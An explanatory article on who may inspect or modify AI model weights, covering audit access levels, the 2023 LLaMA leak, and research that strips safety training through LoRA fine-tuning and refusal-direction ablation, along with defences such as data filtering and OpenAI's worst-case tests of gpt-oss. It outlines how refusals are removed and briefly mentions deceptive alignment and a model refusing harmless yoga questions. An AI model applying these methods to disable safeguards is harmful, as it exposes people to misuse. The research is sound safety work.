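# Who may inspect or modify the weights of safety-trained AI models

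## What model weights are and what different kinds of access allow

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by passing its input through a long series of calculations. Models behave differently from one another mostly because of their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output is good enough. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run, study and change the model. Some developers let anyone download the files, which makes the model open-weight. Developers of closed models keep the files and sell use of the model through an app or an API, which lets a program send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

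Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the effect of that training is stored in the weights. Researchers often need access to the weights, or to the calculations made with them, to find out whether the training worked. People who want to undo the training often need the same access, which is why there is a dispute over who may inspect or modify these models.

### An input passing through a layer

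A model turns text into lists of numbers, and each of its layers turns one list into another. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the basic step as h′ = Wh + b, where h is the input list, h′ is the output list, W is a grid of weights, and b is a list of weights called the bias.

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and puts out two. If the input is (2, 1), the rows of W are (1, 3) and (2, −1), and the bias b is (0, 1), then the first output is 1×2 + 3×1 + 0 = 5 and the second is 2×2 − 1×1 + 1 = 4. The six numbers in W and b are weights, and they stay the same whatever anyone asks the model. The outputs 5 and 4 are activations, which depend on the input and exist only while the model processes it. Real layers handle lists of thousands of numbers, with further operations between the multiplications, but the same distinction applies.

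Suppose that a high second output makes the model more likely to refuse. A gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change a result. Here, the second output rises by 2 for every unit added to the first weight in its row, and by 1 for every unit added to the other weight or to the bias. Training uses gradients to set the direction and size of each weight's change. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. One fine-tuning step meant to lower the second output might lower each of those three numbers by half its gradient. The row (2, −1) with bias 1 becomes (1, −1.5) with bias 0.5, and the second output drops from 4 to 1.

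### Safety training and the safeguards around it

An "aligned" model here means one whose developer has given it safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. Calling a model aligned does not prove that its goals are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They also judge that the standard methods, such as training on human feedback and test attacks by human testers, are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves as its trainers wish while pursuing something else. An observer would see good behaviour in tests whether or not the model was deceptive in this way.

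Safety training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are present in any copy, though a later holder can train them away, as experiments on Meta's Llama models showed. A copy of the weights does not include external safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls that a host runs around a model. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 automatically hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, while Anthropic lifted some safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes two configurations of a single model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos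 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain approved US organisations can use the more permissive one.

A thief who took the weight files would get neither the rerouting nor the approval process. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a model is open-weight. His claim is fair for filters and monitoring but overstated for safety training, since a downloaded model keeps refusing harmful requests until someone modifies it.

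### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes kinds of access to a model in terms taken from software testing. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as selected activations or the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access allows full use of activations, gradients and fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

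Researchers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. The paper also counts querying a version of the model that never had refusal training, or switching off the filters around the model, as black-box access. An evaluator with "black-box access" may therefore have had much more access than a member of the public, or exactly the same.

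Auditors can learn more about a model if they have access to its activations and gradients as well as its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can question the model, but no finite number of acceptable answers rules out pandering. With access to the activations, which record the model's internal state as it processes text, the auditor can train a classifier to guess whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. One failed classifier would prove little, however, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect. Auditors can also use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is far more efficient than guessing.

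*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends the weaker form, black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice and because it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum can still be too little for a particular question.

Auditors can have white-box access to a model without possessing its files. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which auditors can indirectly run any procedure they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, copying is the only thing that requires full white-box access. The developer could provide de facto access through an API or have auditors work in a secure room on its premises, much as International Atomic Energy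 Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

That comparison assumes such an arrangement is built well, and the same authors call designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open research problem. Withholding the files does not by itself keep the weights secret. In the toy layer, someone who sees the outputs for three suitably different known inputs can solve for all six weights.

### Structured access

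The idea of letting people use and even alter a model without giving them its weights goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). The paper starts from the observation that a weight file is both information, which people can read, copy and share, and a tool, which they can run. Publishing the file gives people both, while hosting the model lets them use the tool without getting the information.

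Shevlane doubts that developers can get the same result by publishing some pieces and holding back others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest could not run it at all. Developers also cannot recall information once they have shared it, and recipients can share it further.

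His alternative has two parts. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another, to escape the use controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3. The company approved users, monitored their use and could cut them off. He also considers protecting models that run on the user's own machine, for example by encrypting the weights or making a model break when someone retrains it, but calls this an uphill struggle.

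Outsiders can modify or study a model without being given its weights. Shevlane proposes letting them fine-tune it through the developer, who would vet each proposed change. He also suggests that an outside researcher could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. He leaves open how detailed such analysis could be before it revealed enough to rebuild the model.

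The obvious objection is that this gives developers power. Shevlane makes a good point in reply, which is that open release lets each user do as they like, but this is different from having a say in how everyone else uses the technology. He also answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, including a minimum of access for outside researchers. That depends on somebody imposing the terms, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as still dependent on developers' discretion and often limited to a black-box API.

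### Four things a person can do to a model

"White-box access" covers several acts that differ in what they change and in who keeps control afterwards. The toy layer illustrates these differences.

| Act | In the toy layer | What remains afterwards | Can the host withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internals | Look at the activations (5, 4), or at the six weights | The model is as before; the reader has the knowledge | Further reading, yes |
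| Altering activations during a run | Replace (5, 4) with (5, 1) before the next layer | The model is as before; the altered run has produced its output | Further runs, yes |
| Altering weights on the host's machines | The host stores a version with the row (1, −1.5) and bias 0.5 | A changed version in the host's keeping | Yes |
| Altering a private copy | The same change, on one's own computer | A changed version that its holder can pass on | No |

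Altering activations looks closer to inspection than to modification, because it leaves the weight file unchanged. The usual method is activation steering. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes how a researcher picks a concept and computes a "steering vector" for it, for instance by subtracting the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. The researcher then adds the vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) presents this as a way to change a model's behaviour, including whether it refuses requests, without altering its weights.

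However, Xu and colleagues point out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing the bias, which is a weight. In the toy layer, subtracting 3 from the second output gives (5, 1), as does changing the second bias from 1 to −2, and the two methods agree on every other input as well. Fine-tuning can do more because it also changes W, whose effect depends on the input. For the input (0, 2), the second output is −1 in the original layer, −2.5 in the fine-tuned layer and −4 in the steered layer. Steering is therefore cruder than fine-tuning, but it still modifies the model while it is applied. In experiments on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Xu and colleagues found that increasing the strength of either steering or weight changes pushed the model further towards the target behaviour, up to a plateau, and made its answers less coherent or less relevant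 to the task.

A researcher may suspect that a certain pattern of activations represents a request as harmful. If she can read the model's internals, she can see that the pattern appears when harmful requests arrive. To learn whether refusals depend on it, she has to subtract it and see whether the model stops refusing. If she is right, the model will not refuse requests during that run, and she can keep whatever it writes. A host that permits the experiment cannot prevent this result, but it can log the run, limit who may attempt it and close the account.

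### The policy question

Safety researchers need to do several of these things. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that research on aligning models typically requires fine-tuning, and that research on their internal workings requires full or nearly full access. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) adds that outside evaluators need versions without safety mitigations to learn what a model could do if users disabled its safeguards, though an API can provide these versions without releasing the weights. Defenders sometimes also need models that aren't subject to a host's rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation, CBS News reports, because safeguards on closed models had wrongly flagged their reverse engineering as an attack.

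Publishing the weights permits all four acts in principle, but many researchers still could not perform them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, meaning that a developer has released something, from access, meaning that people have the money, technical means and documentation to use it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but the paper estimates that running it took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in compressed form, or about $200,000 at early-2025 prices. Running it in its original precision cost about $300,000. Full fine-tuning needed 3.25 terabytes of memory, roughly what forty-one H100s hold. Renting hardware or using a smaller model lowers the cost, but a university group might still get more done through a well-built hosted interface than with weights it cannot afford to run.

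Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that which groups should get which kind of access to which parts of a model, and under what circumstances, deserves study as a governance problem of its own. Overly loose access can make safeguards easier to break and spread copies that nobody can recall or observe, while overly tight access delays safety research, concentrates power and shuts out people who would, for example, fine-tune a model for a language it handles badly. Kembery and colleagues are wary of describing access as a "spectrum", since the word may suggest that usefulness and risk rise evenly from one end to the other. The steering example gives some support to that worry, because a host could grant what sounds like a research permission and find that it had also granted a way to turn refusals off.

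*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes a grid for deciding who gets which kind of access to a model. Its rows are governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public, and its columns range from a chat window through a fine-tuning API to downloadable weights. Developers would fill in each cell based on tests of what that group could do with that access, and would commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking it. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution over downloads, which no one can revoke. The grid's values are only hypothetical examples, because they thought evidence on the risks and benefits of each arrangement was generally lacking.

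## Meta's Llama models: a leak, and the removal of safety training

In February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, began offering outside researchers copies of its new language model, LLaMA. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) justified this on scientific grounds, saying that few people had the resources to train or run large models, which made it hard for outsiders to find out how the models worked or to reduce their bias, toxicity and false statements. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and the smaller ones were easier to retrain.

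Meta licensed the weights for noncommercial research and decided case by case who could have them. Academics, industry laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply. Approved applicants received a copy of the weights, which they could run on computers that Meta could not monitor.

The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone uploaded the files to the web forum 4chan as a torrent, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also share pieces of it with others, so there is no central server to switch off. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone submitted a request on Meta's GitHub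 page to add the torrent link there.

In CyberScoop's report, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass the approval process, but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open AI research because of the leak.

Meta tried to get copies taken down. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a repository that it accused of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) alleged that most of the copies other users had made of this repository also infringed, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. GitHub could not remove the torrent. Vaughan-Nichols (2023) wrote in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* that Meta eventually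 gave up on takedowns and embraced the release. This is a journalist's interpretation of Meta's motives, but it fits what Meta did next.

### What vetting could do

Vetting let Meta choose who received the first copies and hold them to a licence. But a single careless or hostile recipient is enough to defeat the scheme. Suppose a company approves 1,000 people and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA by July (Meta, 2023), so checking each applicant closely would have been a very large job.

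Once the torrent was up, Meta's approval process kept out only people who were unwilling to use an unauthorised copy, and they were presumably the ones Meta had least reason to worry about. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. This slightly overstates the difference, since ordinary people could download the torrent too.

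A developer can also mark each copy to trace leaks. Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaked files contained an identifier meant for this purpose, and that the torrent was still available days later. The claim is unconfirmed, but even perfect tracing would only help deter or punish leakers, not recover the files.

In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Their U.S. Senate letter (2023) called the leak regrettable but predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Either would have left approved researchers with no file to pass on, although Meta would still have had to protect its own copy from thieves. The senators acknowledged a drawback, writing that handing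 over the full model allows kinds of research and testing that are harder to do with closed systems.

The senators had little evidence of serious harm at that point. Their examples of LLaMA's use were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. They had better evidence that the model lacked safeguards. ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, but LLaMA wrote it. Meta had trained LLaMA, a foundation model, to predict the next word and not to act as a polite assistant, so anyone who downloaded the leaked files had very little safety training to remove.

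### Llama 2-Chat and the first removals

That changed in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. The release included safety-trained chat versions, which testers inside and outside the company had tried to break. Meta argued that openness makes models safer because many developers and researchers can stress-test them and fix the problems they find. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

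Meta kept some legal control. The Llama 2 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and barred people from using the model to improve rival language models (Fortune, 2023). According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, the Llama 3 licence allows Meta to end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the weights and anything derived from them. A large business would probably comply, but a fraudster has no reason to, and Meta cannot delete the files from his computer.

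Three months after the release, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of all three chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They also did this to Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. Their technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is a common, legitimate and cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that work alongside them.

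The main test consisted of 783 harmful requests in seven categories of misuse. GPT-4 had written most of the requests, based on human examples. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of them, or 95%, while the altered one refused five, or 0.6%. The altered model also refused five of 520 requests in an older test set by other researchers. The fine-tuning had not covered copyright, but the altered model also complied with most of a further 103 requests on that subject. Including these raised its refusal rate on the main test to 1.9%.

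A user could try to get the same result by rewording the request instead of changing the weights. When Lermen and colleagues tested one simple rewording trick, the original models still refused between 35% and 55% of requests. The altered 7- and 70-billion-weight models refused none with the same trick.

The altered model seemed as capable as before. The 70-billion-weight model's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These differences are too small to count as improvements.

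Lermen and colleagues counted refusals mostly by searching for stock phrases, although a person also read all 886 of the large model's answers on their own test. Answers without a refusal can still be wrong or useless, so the experiment shows that the model would comply with harmful requests but not that it would have helped a criminal much. The researchers describe the misuse risk from models of that time as limited and worry about more capable successors. They note that Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes the safety training at length without discussing people who might deliberately train it away. They urge developers to try removing the safety training themselves before a release, as OpenAI later did with its gpt-oss models. They withheld their altered weights, data and exact method.

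### Refusal as a direction

Research into how refusal works produced a cheaper method. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, from five families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and the Chinese models Qwen and Yi.

They first computed a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Suppose that in the toy layer from the previous section, harmful requests give (5, 4) on average and harmless ones give (5, 1). The difference is (0, 3), which is a direction along the second number. Erasing that direction means setting the second number to zero for every input. In a real model, the direction usually involves many numbers.

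When Arditi and colleagues erased this one direction, models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The first experiment indicates that refusal depends on the direction, and the second that adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal.

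They then worked out a permanent change to the weights that has exactly the same effect as erasing the direction during a run. The computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Unlike fine-tuning, the method required neither gradients nor examples of harmful answers.

To measure the effect, they sent 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test, to six of the models. A separate classifier judged whether each answer complied, and the table gives the percentage that did.

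| Model | Original, with default system prompt | Edited, with default system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with that prompt the edit appears to have nearly failed on the largest Llama model. But anyone who runs a private copy can leave the prompt out, so the last column is the relevant one for open weights. The first column is not directly comparable because the original models ran with the prompt, so some of the rise for Llama 2 may come from dropping it.

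The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had scores on the standard ability tests that changed by more than chance would easily explain. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because many of the test's questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse.

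### What the experiments taught about refusal

The same work helped to explain an attack that doesn't require access to the target model's weights. Certain strings of apparent nonsense, added to the end of a harmful request, make a model comply. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string in the smallest Qwen model and found that it suppressed the refusal direction almost to its level for a harmless request. The parts of the model that normally contribute most to that direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the string. Someone with only black-box access could have seen that the string worked but not how. The researchers tested only one string on one model, so other attacks may work differently.

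*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later findings that complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent "this request is harmful" separately from "I should refuse", so a trick can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A host might be able to monitor the harmfulness signal and stop the run when it appears, even if the refusal has been suppressed. Someone who has removed the refusals from a private copy would have no reason to monitor it this way.

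*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks an ability, and refusals because the question is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to the rest. Steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Erasing the directions left other components of refusal in place. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024 is therefore better understood as an effective way to control refusal than as a full account of it. They had warned that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

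### Why removal is cheap

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The largest LLaMA was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Safety training comes afterwards and mainly changes what the model does with what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who say that fine-tuning usually produces a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring the hidden abilities back.

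The two removal experiments fit this description, because both greatly changed the model's behaviour with a small, simple change to its weights. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 contains a million weights, but the simplest LoRA addition to it has only 2,000 adjustable numbers, one for each row and each column. Such an addition can make only a narrow range of changes, but that appears to be enough to turn off refusals. The test scores also fit, since a model that had lost its knowledge along with its refusals would have done worse on MMLU.

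Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can have this effect, including through a hosted fine-tuning service. A hospital or law firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could unintentionally make it less safe.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which trains the model against a simulated attacker. The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes the model to bring back the unwanted behaviour, and the developer adjusts the weights to make these attempts less effective. The paper applied TAR to refusals and to knowledge about weapons. It claimed that TAR was the first method to withstand the range of attacks the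 team tried, and concluded that progress on the problem was tractable.

Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) then tested TAR with their own attacks. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent, and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR as a comparison in their own experiments because it was delicate and took a lot of computation. More generally, they report that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer.

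This evidence is hard to use when deciding whether to release a model, because it covers only the attacks that the safeguard's inventors thought of. A developer can respond to a new attack on a hosted model by changing the safeguards, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

### Removing the knowledge instead

If fine-tuning only uncovers knowledge already in the model, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out from the start. Lermen and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2023 but doubted it would help much with information that has both good and bad uses. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical except for their data. Some were trained on unfiltered data, while for the others the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats.

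The filter first flagged documents that contained two or more words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. In the milder version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents from the last part of the training data and restored those it classified as harmless. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main body of data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

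O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge outside biology did not suffer.

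O'Brien and colleagues' main result is that the filtered models substantially resisted tampering throughout up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it rapidly disabled circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's activations when it deals with a dangerous subject.

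The 10,000 steps are less impressive in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They see the shortage of suitable text as a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble because it would require experts. This argument is plausible for an amateur working alone but less reassuring for a state or a well-funded group. The researchers also concede that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such data relates to the success of the attack.

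An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when shown the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several attacks than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. That holds for the small models in the experiment, but a more capable model might explain or combine documents that a novice could not follow, which the experiment could not test.

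For a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model would search only for trusted users. This would let a vaccine researcher get the information while withholding it from anonymous customers. With open weights, anyone can connect the model to any database.

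Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing them removes the fact, whereas a model can be insulting or attempt a harmful task without precise knowledge. If somebody removed a filtered model's refusals, it would therefore try to help with a biological weapon but do it badly, and it would presumably write a fraudulent email as well as any other model.

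Training the filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, as an added safeguard, did not work. It often raised their scores, perhaps because it exposed them to more biology in general. The experiments were also limited to small models that had no chat training and were not competitive with other open-weight models of their size. Because developers have to filter the data before training begins, the method cannot protect the many capable models that are already public.

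### Altered models in 2026

In March 2023 CyberScoop wrote that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill. By 2026 free software could remove a model's refusals automatically, a process that users call "abliteration". *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, says that the FT removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The software's developer said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

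Those figures are the author's own, and downloads don't show how many people use the models or how many use them to do harm. But an independent count is consistent with them. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of this type in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Some of the demand is probably innocent, since ordinary chatbots also annoy people by refusing harmless requests. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for safety, told WXXI News that a task that once required a senior data scientist now needs only a laptop costing about $400. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but a test by the Financial Times supports his claim.

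Arditi and colleagues' 2024 assessment of the risk of releasing weights now looks too optimistic. They acknowledged that their method made safety training slightly easier to remove, but argued that it did not substantially alter the risk, because people could already remove the training by fine-tuning. Only people who knew how to fine-tune a model could do that, but the law firm Akerman says that the 2026 software made techniques that had been public since 2024 usable without specialist knowledge. However, safety researchers learned much of what they now know about refusal from the same paper, and someone else might well have found the direction soon afterwards.

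The press tests of 2026 show that ordinary safety training can still be removed easily. The reporters measured whether the altered models would answer, not how much dangerous knowledge they contained, so the tests do not settle whether filtering training data would remain effective in a large, current model. By 2025, several developers had said that they filtered harmful material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Anyone who downloads such a model can measure its knowledge, but cannot tell from the announcement whether the filtering was thorough.

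Companies now sell models whose safety training has been removed. In August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on August 31 a startup in Palo Alto launched a version of it without many of the usual safeguards. The startup advertises it as AI that "doesn't say no".

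## Deciding whether to publish weights: gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's 2026 rules

Users can remove a published model's safety training, so testing only the released version gives a poor idea of what they could do with it. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it therefore trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at harmful work and compared the result with models that people could already use.

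### OpenAI's worst-case test

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss at length but could not build an equally good model from scratch. Lermen and colleagues had only wanted to make Llama 2-Chat comply with harmful requests, but the OpenAI team also wanted to know how much more capable an attacker could make gpt-oss.

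OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favour the attempts at a task that score well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it for biology and for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI that improves itself, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level.

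OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser, because it had found that browsing raised scores on tests of biological risk. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's own data, and laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions.

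They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the ordinary version.

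| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
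| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It beat the human expert baseline on the long written answers but not on debugging protocols.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In five simulated computer networks, all the models scored zero without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from weak general competence, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that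 it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching source code on his own machine might manage that many, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The experiment also found little sign that filtering had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet o4-mini did no better at biology than one would expect once the team had removed its refusals. This is consistent with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, whose stricter filter removed every flagged document, because halving a dataset leaves many documents on the same subjects.

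### The argument from small marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues give two grounds for release. The retrained model was on the whole weaker than o3, which was itself below High, and it added little to what people could already do with public open-weight models. They say these findings contributed to the decision, along with other factors.

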